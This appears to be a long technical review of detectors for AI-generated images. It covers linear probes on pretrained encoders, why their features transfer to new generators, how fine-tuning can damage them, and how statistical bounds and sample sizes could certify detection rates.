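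Even these rates apply only to images that nobody has altered to avoid detection. The same study attacked each detector with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in the direction that most changes the detector's answer. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for most viewers to notice. OmniAID's accuracy fell from 93.25% to zero, and none of the twenty detectors scored above 1.75%. The attacks used full knowledge of each detector, so they show what a determined opponent could do to a published model. Ordinary users of a new generator would not produce such images by accident.

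### Models that answer in words

A user can also ask a general-purpose vision-language model whether a picture is real. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such models perform worse than specialist detectors when the task is only to classify images. Hashmi and colleagues mention that in June 2025, people asked Grok, the assistant on X, about AI-generated videos of missile strikes, and it gave wrong or contradictory answers about the same video. This anecdote involves video and a model that has since been replaced, so it is weak evidence of current models' accuracy on images.

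Figures are firmer for models fine-tuned as detectors. On the 14 generators behind FOX's AUC of 97.4%, SIDA averaged 86.3% and FakeVLM 51.0%. SIDA's results varied widely, with 99.7% on DALL-E 3, 82.3% on GPT Image 2 and 61.1% on DALL-E 2, the oldest of the three. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that learning to write explanations interferes with detection. Their own system had an AUC of 93.4% when they trained it to do both at once, four points lower than when they trained and froze the detector before training the part that writes explanations.

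Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about a single model in *MIRAGE*. They fine-tuned theirs on labelled examples, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model can answer at once or reason first. They report that it beat the leading detectors by 5% on their own benchmark and by 10% on public ones. As with SaySee's lead, this result comes from the method's developers, and the comparison doesn't separate out images from generators released after training.

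A model that answers only "real" or "fake" gives the user no threshold to adjust. If it labels 8% of generated images as real, a newsroom that can accept only 1% can't reduce the rate by requiring a higher score. Asking the model for the probability that an image is real helps only if the fakes it misses get lower probabilities than genuine photographs. SaySee produces a continuous score, so a user can adjust its threshold. But on one recent collection, the threshold its developers had chosen gave a balanced accuracy of 58.8%, although the AUC was 87.5%.

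## Why do pretrained features transfer to new generators, and does fine-tuning preserve this?

Some of the most accurate detectors of images from recent generators are linear probes on a frozen encoder, and the probes' generated training images all come from one old model. If such a probe recognises images from generators it never trained on, the encoder's features must already contain something that separates real images from generated ones. A buyer needs to know what that is, because images from the next generator may lack it.

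### Linear probes on newer encoders

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to seven encoders newer than the CLIP model in UnivFD. They trained the probes and retrained UnivFD on the same images, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generator. Their test collections included Chameleon, which contains generated images from online art communities, and AIGI-Now, which covers nine recent generators, among them GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana.

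| Encoder under the probe | Released | Chameleon, real images recognised | Chameleon, generated images caught | Chameleon, balanced accuracy | AIGI-Now, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (UnivFD) | 2021 | 76.3% | 44.1% | 60.2% | 53.1% |
| SigLIP | 2023 | 48.0% | 73.2% | 60.6% | 85.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 2023 | 37.3% | 91.4% | 64.4% | 89.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 88.4% | 83.3% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
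| DINOv3 | 2025 | 93.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2025 | 94.8% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| PE | 2025 | 97.0% | 94.8% | 95.9% | 89.1% |

DINOv3 learned from images alone, and the others are vision-language models. The seventh encoder, DINOv2, is DINOv3's 2023 predecessor, and its probe was 60.8% accurate on Chameleon. The DINOv3 probe averaged 94.0% over four collections from social media and forums, compared with 85.0% for DDA, the best specialised detector. On AIGI-Now, no specialised detector exceeded 69.5%. The lead was small on AIGI-Holmes, a set of ten newer generators, where PE reached 97.8% and the specialised detector AIDE reached 97.0%.

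More elaborate designs did not help. When Zhou and colleagues put PE inside AIDE, accuracy on Chameleon was 91.4%, compared with 95.9% for the plain probe.

The probes have weaknesses, though. On WildRF, a collection of images from social media, the MetaCLIP 2 probe caught 97.9% of generated images but flagged more than half of the real ones. The DINOv3 probe's detection rate fell from 93.0% to 64.7% for generated images recaptured from a screen or print, and to 71.2% for those sent through a social app. For images with only one edited region, detection rates were between 45% and 62%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the probe misses such edits because it uses one set of features for the whole image, which the unedited parts dominate.

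### Did the encoders learn from generated images on the web?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer encoders' success to generated images in their pretraining data. They counted web addresses from Civitai and Liblib, two sites for generated images, in successive releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that the number rose rapidly from 2023.

A vision-language model could learn about AI-generated images directly from captions. To look for evidence of this, the researchers assembled phrases about authenticity ("fake", "AI generated"), content ("sunset", "portrait") and source ("Midjourney"), and found the phrase whose text vector was closest to the generated images in each collection. On Chameleon, the closest phrase was "AI generated" for PE and MetaCLIP 2 but "modern design" for the original CLIP. The researchers also collected 3,000 images from a Midjourney forum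 in late 2025, after all these encoders had been released. For PE and MetaCLIP 2, the closest phrase to those images was "midjourney_images".

DINOv3 has no text encoder, so the researchers compared two versions with the same architecture. One was trained on about 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images, which include no generated images. With a probe on each, the satellite version correctly identified 94.8% of Chameleon's real images but only 12.1% of the generated ones, while the web version identified 89.5% of the generated ones.

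The satellite comparison is weaker than it looks because it removes ordinary photographs as well as generated images. An encoder never trained on ordinary photographs may lack useful features for any web picture, and its probe may classify nearly everything as real for that reason. A better control would use the same web data without the generated images, or a web crawl from before such images became common. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not retrain encoders of this size, and they make no definitive causal claim.

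The text evidence also fits their accuracy results poorly. MetaCLIP, from 2023, already placed Chameleon's generated images closest to "AI generated", but its probe was only 64.4% accurate on them. SigLIP 2 placed them closest to "genuine", yet its probe was 85.9% accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute SigLIP 2's "genuine" match to its older training data, collected in 2022. If they are right, something other than recent generated images in the training data made its probe accurate.

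The probe's improvement on Chameleon from MetaCLIP to MetaCLIP 2 came entirely from real images, where accuracy rose from 37.3% to 94.8%. The share of generated images it detected hardly changed. Pretraining on generated images could explain the gain, by giving the probe a cleaner boundary between real and generated images, but so could pretraining on a wider range of real photographs.

*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan et al., 2026) found stronger evidence for exposure to generated images during pretraining. Used as a zero-shot detector with the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo", PE averaged 86.5% balanced accuracy over nine collections from the web and social platforms, slightly above the 84.8% of an ordinary PE probe trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An encoder could hardly learn what "AI generated" refers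 to without captioned examples.

They then used the two text vectors as the probe's starting weights and trained it in small steps on the Stable Diffusion images. This raised the average to 92.9%, compared with 84.3% for random starting weights and the same step size. Swapping the two phrases lowered the average to 38.7%. Across five vision-language models, the text vectors improved the probe only for the three that placed Chameleon's generated images closest to "AI generated".

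The same study explains why a probe can underuse an encoder. When Cai and colleagues projected features from web collections onto the direction that best separated the two classes, the real and generated scores overlapped by 1.1% for PE and 9.0% for DINOv3. But probes trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 94.3% with DINOv3 features and 84.8% with PE features. PE's features allowed a good linear boundary for new generators, but the probe trained on one old generator didn't learn it. In the earlier bound for learning across sources, a small λ guarantees that a good detector exists but doesn't identify it.

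### Accuracy on generators that the encoder cannot have seen

If the newer encoders lead because they saw images from particular generators in pretraining, their lead should shrink on generators that appeared too late for either the older or newer encoder to have seen. MetaCLIP 2 was 28.6 points more accurate than MetaCLIP on Chameleon, but only 1.5 points more accurate on AIGI-Now, whose closed generators Zhou and colleagues describe as unseen in pretraining. SigLIP 2 was 25.3 points more accurate than SigLIP on Chameleon and 0.9 points less accurate on AIGI-Now.

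Some of AIGI-Now's nine generators came out before the 2025 encoders, so those encoders may have trained on images from them. MetaCLIP is older than all nine, so it learned the features behind its 89.2% without any of their images, although it may have trained on images from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion.

OpenCLIP is a stricter case because LAION published its training data in 2022, months before the public release of Stable Diffusion, so modern generated images must have been very rare in that data. In Cai and colleagues' tests, an OpenCLIP probe was 86.3% accurate on AIGI-Now and a DINOv3 probe 85.6%, but the OpenCLIP probe averaged only 61.3% on the nine web collections. A larger version of PE than the one Zhou and colleagues used reached 94.6% on AIGI-Now, so newer encoders can still have an advantage there.

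Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, included two generators newer than every encoder they tested, PixelDiT (November 2025) and Scale-RAE (January 2026). They generated the images themselves and again trained their probes only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the AUC for separating these images from photographs in the RAISE collection.

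| Encoder | Firefly | PixelDiT | Scale-RAE | Mean over ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 89.5% | 83.6% | 91.6% | 84.9% |
| MetaCLIP | 85.1% | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 92.9% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| DINOv3, base size | 73.2% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DINOv3, largest size | 92.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

None of these encoders can have trained on images from PixelDiT or Scale-RAE, yet most of the probes ranked those images very well. These probes did worse on Firefly, a generator from 2023, so difficulty did not simply increase with release date. Encoder size also mattered. Both DINOv3 versions were trained on the same web data, but their mean AUCs differ by more than nine points, so the content of the training images can't explain all the differences between old and new encoders.

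### Which differences do the features pick up?

Cozzolino and colleagues looked for the cue by making near-perfect copies of real photographs. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. One version of this process, called DDIM, involves no randomness once it has started, so it can also run approximately backwards. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take a real photograph and run the process backwards part of the way, which adds some noise.
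2. Run it forwards again to remove the noise.
3. Give the resulting copy to a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A short round trip produces a copy that looks almost identical to the photograph. The experiment used 1,000 photographs and two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The average score passed 0.5, the threshold for "generated", well before the copies differed noticeably from the originals. The copies showed the same scenes as the originals, so strange hands or impossible shadows can't explain the scores.

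The next test separated low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness and colour across an image, from high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The researchers took photographs whose copies the detector usually flagged as generated and combined the low frequencies of one version with the high frequencies of the other. Detectors built on DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 classified these hybrids mostly by their low frequencies. They tended to label a hybrid as generated when its low frequencies came from the copy, even though its fine detail came from the photograph. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also reports a low-frequency signal spread across the whole image.

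The copies also varied less than the photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this in the compressed representation where the generator works, using effective dimensionality:

ED = exp(−Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the total variance in direction *j*. With two directions, equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The measure fell as the round trip grew longer, and recovered only partly for the longest trips. Diffusion models may therefore reproduce only part of the variation in real images.

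This account fits several observations. Moderate compression and resizing mainly remove fine detail, and the DINOv3 detector's accuracy stayed fairly stable under both. Autoencoders also leave most of their traces in fine detail. Zhou and colleagues found that their probes caught at most 17% of photographs passed through an autoencoder, while DDA, which trains on such images, caught between 68% and almost 100%. But Cozzolino and colleagues ran their copying experiment only with the generator their detector had trained on and a close relative of it, so the experiment doesn't prove that PixelDiT's images contain the same cue.

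Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) reached a different answer for the original CLIP in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*. They built SynthCLIC, which pairs real photographs with images that four recent diffusion models generated from the photographs' captions. They also defined 168 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". Each pair gives a direction in CLIP's feature space, much as the phrases "an AI-generated image" and "a real image" do.

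Among images of the same class, those with cleaner framing and low-light rendering tended to get higher "generated" scores, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.31, respectively. Images that looked like instant film or documentary photography tended to get lower scores. No single description accounted for much, but a classifier that used only the 168 descriptions had an AUC of 83.4%, compared with 92.1% for the full probe. These correlations don't prove that the detector relies on polish. Polish and low-frequency traces may overlap, since clean low-light rendering also affects gradual changes in brightness.

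Willi and colleagues' probes learned directions that depended heavily on the training images. They measured mean average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones and, unlike AUC, depends on the class proportions. The SynthCLIC probe scored 0.92 on SynthCLIC but 0.42 on CNNSpot, a collection made mostly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. A probe trained on CNNSpot scored 0.96 there and 0.52 on SynthCLIC. The two probes' correlations with the 168 descriptions were essentially unrelated. Training on SynthCLIC, CNNSpot and a third collection together gave 0.87 on SynthCLIC and 0.88 on CNNSpot, so a detector using CLIP's features could work on both families of generators once its training set covered them.

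### What the explanations predict for a later generator

The results for MetaCLIP on AIGI-Now and for PixelDiT count against the strong version of the exposure explanation, which holds that an encoder is useful because its pretraining data included images from each particular generator. If that were true, a detector should fail on a generator released a year after its encoder's data cutoff, until the developer switched to a newer encoder.

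A weaker and more plausible version is that the encoder has learned a general notion of AI-generated images from many captioned examples. If so, accuracy should be good as long as the new images resemble those that people have previously posted as AI-generated. It should fall if the generator produces a look that people have rarely labelled that way, such as badly lit phone snapshots.

If the low-frequency explanation is right, by contrast, the style of those snapshots shouldn't matter much, because the trace comes from the generation process. The detector should keep working until some generator reproduces the missing variation. A new generation process might also remove the trace, although this has not generally happened so far. On VAR, which generates images without diffusion, Zhou and colleagues' PE and DINOv3 probes were 93.5% and 92.2% accurate.

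If polish is the main cue, users could defeat the detector by asking for careless photographs. A tester could compare these explanations by generating polished and careless images of the same scenes with one new model. None of the explanations can be used to predict an accuracy figure.

### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, but developers often fine-tune the encoder as well. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning the whole network gave about 2 points higher in-distribution accuracy than a linear probe, but about 7 points lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

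As a small example of the mechanism, suppose an encoder has one feature, *a* + *b*, where *a* is the strength of a trace left by an old generator and *b* is the strength of a trace left by a new one. The detector multiplies the feature by a weight *v* and should output 1 for a generated image with a trace of strength 1. Only the old trace occurs in training.

A linear probe learns *v* = 1, which is correct for both generators. Fine-tuning also changes the feature. If *v* starts at zero, gradient descent in small steps on the squared error ends with *v* ≈ 0.79 and the feature 1.27*a* + *b*. Training has increased the weight on the old generator's trace, *a*, and left the weight on the new generator's trace, *b*, unchanged, so a smaller *v* is enough to fit the old generator. The output for the old generator is 1.27 × 0.79 ≈ 1, the correct value, but the output for the new one is only 0.79.

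If *v* already equals 1 when fine-tuning starts, there is no training error to correct, so the feature stays intact. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a linear probe first and fine-tuning from there. In their tests, this raised OOD accuracy by about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repair the model afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a zero-shot model such as CLIP and then averages every weight with its original value:

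θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned.

For a linear classifier, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. Suppose positive scores mean "generated", and an image from a new generator gets +1.0 from the zero-shot model and −0.4 from the fine-tuned one. With equal weighting (α = 0.5), the average is +0.3, which is correct. An image from the old generator might get −0.2 and +3.0, and the average of +1.4 is also correct. This equality doesn't hold for a deep network, but the averaged weights often work well because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot model and stayed fairly close to it. On five distribution shifts of ImageNet, WiSE-FT improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and it also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself.

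Both studies concern object recognition and similar tasks. For detection, averaging can only recover abilities the zero-shot model already had, so it recovers little from the original CLIP and more from PE. Cai and colleagues' text-based starting weights may help for a related reason, because gentle training keeps the probe close to a direction that already works.

### Conflicting results for low-rank fine-tuning

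Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 1,024 by 1,024 and the rank is 8, *B* and *A* together contain 16,384 trainable numbers, about 1.6% of the number in *W*. The low rank limits the form of the change to *W*, but the features can still change a lot.

Zhou and colleagues applied LoRA to three encoders, using the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 images as for their probes, and accuracy on Chameleon fell every time.

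| Encoder | Frozen, with linear probe | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | 93.0% | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| PE | 95.9% | 71.9% | 63.5% |
| DINOv3 | 91.4% | 80.3% | 71.8% |

They conclude that the encoders overfitted to one generator and lost more general features. Cozzolino and colleagues also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in their study LoRA raised DINOv3's mean AUC from 98.8% to 99.5%, the best result of all. Its AUC on Firefly images rose from 92.2% to 97.4%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note the same disagreement in the wider literature.

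Both studies adapted DINOv3, so the choice of encoder can't explain the conflict, but the metric might. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and LoRA could have moved scores across that threshold while mostly preserving their order. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of high average precision with much lower accuracy, using a probe on a frozen PE encoder. On images from social media, the probe had an average precision of 95.3% but an accuracy of only 70.7%, because it caught 99.5% of the generated images but also wrongly flagged 58.2% of the real ones.

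Moving the threshold can also raise accuracy on one collection and lower it on another. For one version of Cai and colleagues' PE detector, a higher threshold raised accuracy on web images from 77.1% to 96.6% but lowered it on standard benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%. Zhou and colleagues don't report AUC for their LoRA models, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 63.5% a better threshold would reverse.

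The training and test data differed too. Cozzolino and colleagues trained on a version of GenImage corrected for known biases, such as differences in JPEG compression between real and generated images, while Zhou and colleagues used the standard version. A LoRA model trained on the standard version could strengthen features that respond to compression, whereas a probe can only reweight the features it is given. Cozzolino and colleagues also tested every generator against real photographs from RAISE alone. A detector could separate generated images from RAISE photographs almost perfectly and still flag many of the varied real images in Chameleon as generated.

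A probe's training data can cause large errors even when the encoder is frozen. Lee and colleagues tested PE probes on recent photographs from smartphones and stock-image sites. A probe trained on 50,000 images from the OpenFake dataset classified 29.7% of them as real. Another, trained on 10,000 images that the researchers selected for variety, including modern photographs, classified 98.3% as real.

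The metric is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at least one adapted encoder also does well at a fixed threshold. Cai and colleagues' comparison includes ARA, a detector that adapts DINOv3 under a training constraint. ARA was 95.4% accurate on Chameleon, compared with 91.7% for a frozen DINOv3 probe, and averaged 97.2% on the nine web collections, compared with 94.3%. Its training data may have contributed to this lead, but the result shows that an adapted encoder can stay accurate on web images.

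Another possible cause is the choice of when to stop training. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that studies in this area often describe this choice vaguely or base it on the test results. Choosing the saved version that does best on the test generators makes fine-tuning look safer than it is, because a developer preparing for an unreleased generator has no images from it to test on.

To settle the conflict, researchers could train a frozen and a LoRA version of one encoder on each version of GenImage, test all four detectors on both sets of test images, and report AUC and accuracy for each. If the LoRA models' AUC on Chameleon stayed high while their accuracy fell, the threshold would be the main problem. If their AUC fell only after training on the standard GenImage, the bias in that dataset would be the more likely cause. If it fell after training on both versions, that would support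 Zhou and colleagues' view that adapting to one generator destroys features needed for others.

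## Can results on past generators bound the error on the next one?

A detector's results on past generators might give a figure for its accuracy on the next one, which an explanation of why it transfers doesn't provide. To turn those results into a certificate, a tester can treat each generator, instead of each image, as one random draw from a population of generators, then calculate a statistical upper bound on the share of that population on which the detector fails. This is the most promising route to a guarantee in advance, but it requires dozens of generators and assumes that they are independent draws from a population that doesn't change.

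### Sampling sources before images

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, extend a 2011 conference paper on the theory of learning from randomly drawn data sources. Their main example is blood analysis, where each patient is a separate source because cell measurements vary between patients. A laboratory has expert-labelled cells from many patients and wants to label the next patient's cells. The classifier receives each new cell along with an unlabelled sample of that patient's cells, so it can adjust to the patient. A detector could use a batch of images from a new generator in the same way, but a platform seldom knows which uploads came from the same generator.

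Their theorem limits the difference between the average loss in training and the expected loss on a new source. With *N* sources and *n* examples from each, the limit has the form

A · ((ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/*n*)^(*s*/2) + B/√*N* + C · √(ln(1/δ)/*N*),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level, and A, B, C and *s* depend on the loss and the kind of classifier. More examples per source reduce only the first term. Halving the other two takes four times as many sources.

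### How many generators does a bound need?

Suppose a buyer wants a detector that catches at least 90% of any generator's images, and a tester finds that it does so on all *n* generators tried. If the detector would fail on a share *p* of the population, *n* independent draws would all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any *p* that makes this probability less than 5%, which leaves

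*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the ordinary test set bound with generators in place of images.

| Generators tested, all passed | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 291 | 1.0% |

The NTIRE 2026 competition used 42 generators, and the datasets in Ren and colleagues' comparison covered 291. The table gives the limits for no failures on that many generators. Even two failures among 42 would raise the limit from 6.9% to about 14%.

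Testing more images from each generator doesn't lower the limit. With a million images from each of ten generators, we would know the detector's accuracy on those ten almost exactly, and so whether it passed on each one, but the limit would still be 26%.

A tester who hasn't set a target in advance can use the worst result in the sample, because the same formula gives an upper limit on the share of generators that would produce a worse one. In the comparison by Hashmi and colleagues, the detector D3's lowest balanced accuracy across ten generators was 76.0%. If those generators were independent draws, then at 95% confidence, at most 26% of the population would give D3 a lower score. But D3 attracts attention because its worst score was the highest among twenty detectors. Correcting for this selection by dividing the 5% error probability by twenty raises the limit to 45%.

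If eleven generators arrive in random order, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the eleventh is the worst is 1/11, or about 9%. This is lower than the 26% limit because it averages over lucky and unlucky samples of ten, whereas the limit has to hold for 95% of samples, including fairly lucky ones.

### Training for the bad cases

Blanchard and colleagues' theorem concerns average loss, which can be low even if a detector fails completely on a few generators. No guarantee can cover the worst possible generator unless we restrict how generators may differ. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise in which the developer chooses what share of sources the model should handle well.

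Suppose a detector's miss rates on ten generators are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 60%. The 90% quantile is 12%, because nine of the ten rates are no higher than that. A second detector misses 14% of every generator's images. A developer who wants the lowest 90% quantile would pick the first detector, while one who cares only about the worst case would pick the second. Quantile risk minimisation trains a model to minimise a chosen quantile of its loss across sources.

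The developer has to estimate this quantile from the sources available. Eastwood and colleagues' algorithm places a small bell curve over each observed loss and adds the curves together. The resulting distribution extends beyond the largest loss in training, so it allows for a new source worse than any seen. How much worse depends on the assumed width of the curves.

They prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of sources and the number of images per source both grow. One of the two error terms disappears only as the number of sources grows, and they acknowledge that a tight bound requires many sources. With ten generators, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none belongs to the worst 5% of the population, so a small sample will often contain no example of the failures that worry the buyer most.

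The method did reduce bad failures on wildlife photographs, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The 90% quantile of the loss across test cameras was 2.73 with ordinary training and 1.81 when the method targeted that quantile. Average loss also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98. On five other benchmarks, Eastwood and colleagues compared only average accuracy, because four or six sources are too few to compare quantiles meaningfully.

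### Conformal prediction with one image per generator

Ordinary conformal prediction fails on a new generator because the new generator's images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) show in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* how to restore exchangeability when data come in groups, such as repeated measurements on the same patients. They study numerical predictions, but the argument also works for a detector's scores. The tester picks one image at random from each of *k* generators, scores each image by the probability that the detector gives to "real", and sets the threshold from these *k* scores as usual. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the score with rank 0.95 · (*k* + 1), rounded up.

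If the generators are independent draws from one population, the selected images are too, and the usual guarantee extends to an image from a new generator. With 42 generators, the threshold is the 41st smallest score. With ten, it would be the 11th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the detector has to include "generated" in every output, even for real photographs. In Dunn and colleagues' version, a useful result at 95% coverage requires more than 19 groups, however many observations each group has.

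Using one image per generator discards most of the data and makes the result depend on which images the tester picks. Repeating the selection and averaging makes the result more stable but lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95% to 90%, although in Dunn and colleagues' simulations actual coverage stayed near or above the target. Another version uses every observation and gives smaller prediction sets, but its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows without limit. In one simulation, its coverage was below the 90% target with up to about 35 groups.

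The guarantee averages over generators as well as images, so a detector that catches every image from 19 of 20 generators and none from the other has 95% coverage. A buyer worried about meeting a generator that the detector misses next year would learn more from the limit on the share of generators on which it fails.

### Are generators independent draws?

Many generators share designs, components and training data. Five of Hashmi and colleagues' ten generators are FLUX.1, FLUX.2 or adapted versions of them, and three are versions of Stable Diffusion. The detector PROBE scored between 49.5% and 55.5% on all five FLUX models, which looks like one failure counted five times. SICA scored between 70.5% and 97.0% on the same five, so related generators don't always give the same result. Depending on the detector, the sample is probably worth between four independent draws, one per family, and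 ten. With four draws, a detector that passed every one could still fail on up to 53% of the population. If 291 generators came from 30 families whose members always passed or failed together, this limit would be 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

It is also unclear what counts as one generator. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Detectors Fail*, which introduced PROBE, that even a collection of images from many generators covers only a few points in a much larger space, because each model can produce far more variation than its default settings show. They trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make images that a detector would classify as real, with a penalty for differing too much from the original images. Retraining a ResNet-50 detector on these images raised its balanced accuracy by an average of 14.6 points over seven benchmarks, without adding a new generator.

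A generator can pass a test at its default settings and fail at others. For the bound to be useful to a platform, each draw should include the prompts, settings and adapters that people use.

Benchmark authors don't choose generators at random, either. They tend to use models they can run themselves, and nine of the ten that Hashmi and colleagues used have public weights. A tester could list every generator released in the past year and draw from the list at random. The resulting bound would still give an obscure generator the same weight as one that produces a third of a platform's uploads, unless the tester gave popular generators a higher chance of selection.

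Even a random sample of past generators doesn't include next year's. Suppose a detector would fail on 2% of the generators released so far but on 30% of those released next year. It would have a 30% chance of passing on all 59 of a random sample of current generators. The resulting 5% limit on its failure rate would be correct for current generators, but the rate for next year's would be six times that limit. The same problem may have affected Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, since they warn that the test cameras may not come from the same population as the training cameras.

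Generators may also change in response to detectors. RealGen, a 2025 method from Cao and colleagues, improves a generator's photorealism using rewards based on a detector. If a developer uses such a method against a published detector, the next generator is not an independent draw, because its design depends on the detector under test.

### Could a trend replace the fixed population?

If generators are getting harder to detect at a steady rate, a tester could fit a line to accuracy against release date and extend it by a year. The tester would then have to assume that the trend and the scatter around it will stay the same, instead of assuming a fixed population of generators.

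Hashmi and colleagues' results give ten points for each detector. For D3, the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points a year and predicts a balanced accuracy of 89% on a generator from 2027. For SICA, the line falls by 3.7 points a year and predicts 79%. Neither slope is clearly different from zero. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the score on one new generator, extends from the line's value by

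*t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*),

where *s* is the typical scatter around the line, *x* is the year of the prediction, *x̄* is the mean release year, *S* is the sum of squared distances from that mean, and *t* is about 2.31 for ten points. D3's scatter is 7.8 points and the square root is 1.28, so the interval is 89% plus or minus 23 points. SICA's is 79% plus or minus 33 points, which runs from below chance to above 100%. Rescaling the accuracies would remove the impossible values, but ten points would still say little about 2027.

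More generators would narrow the interval only up to a point, because the 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the new generator itself, which past data cannot reduce. If D3's scatter stayed the same, its interval would still extend about 15 points either way after hundreds of generators. The calculation also treats the ten scores as independent, but the FLUX models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

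### When generated images match real ones

Even a large random sample of past generators can't support a guarantee for every future one, because detection has a limit. The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the generator's images and real ones. That is 60% when TV is 0.2, and it approaches 50% as TV approaches zero. This limit applies to any detector that judges a single image by its content. Hashmi and colleagues point out that a generator can reproduce a memorised photograph exactly, in which case no detector can tell from the image alone where it came from.

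The limit is less severe for groups of images. If a platform knows that 100 images from one account are either all real or all generated, and a detector is right on 60% of each kind, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. This figure assumes that the detector's errors on those images are independent. If real and generated images had identical distributions, the vote would be no better than guessing.

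To reach the limit, generated images would have to match photographs in every measurable respect, not just look real to people. There is good evidence that current ones don't match them that closely. For each of the ten generators Hashmi and colleagues tested, at least one detector reached 95%. At face value, that implies a distance of at least 0.9, although file preparation and picking the best of twenty detectors on small samples may inflate the figure. Cozzolino and colleagues' near-perfect results on PixelDiT and Scale-RAE also suggest a large distance.

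Another trace appears when a generator reproduces an existing image. Hashmi and colleagues ran images backwards through a generator, regenerated them and compared the results with the originals. The copies of generated images were closer to their originals than the copies of real images were, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.967 compared with 0.929. A score that combined this with three other measures of similarity had an AUC of 88.5% for telling generated images from real ones. The test used generated images only from generators released no later than 2024, so it doesn't show that the newest models leave the same trace.

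The same study also contains a possible sign that the gap is closing. The researchers collected 3,000 images of unknown origin from Reddit and counted how many were too hard to reproduce to be classed as generated. The count was 1,116 with a threshold set for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, and between 55 and 79 with thresholds set for four newer configurations. They forecast a further decline. However, they scored every Reddit image using Stable Diffusion 3 but set each threshold using the generator it was meant for. The scores may not be comparable, so the drop is weak evidence of how close newer generators are to real photographs.

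## What can be certified once a new generator is available?

A detector's accuracy on a generator is easiest to establish after the generator comes out, because a tester can use the generator to produce a few hundred correctly labelled images within hours. With labels, the tester doesn't need the calibration assumption that the suitability filter needs for unlabelled uploads. The test images also come from the generator that the claim is about, so the claim doesn't depend on a theory of distribution shift.

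### How many images does a test need?

Suppose a tester generates 29 images and the detector catches all of them. If its true detection rate were below 90%, the chance of this would be less than 0.9^29, or 4.7%. The tester can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. To claim at least 95%, the detector must catch all of 59 images, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%. These limits come from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, the same formula that gave a 5% limit on the failure rate when a detector passed the test on 59 generators. Here the samples are images, which are much easier to obtain than generators, but the result covers only one generator.

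The table gives the number of images needed for each claim at 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Detection rate of at least 90% | At least 95% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

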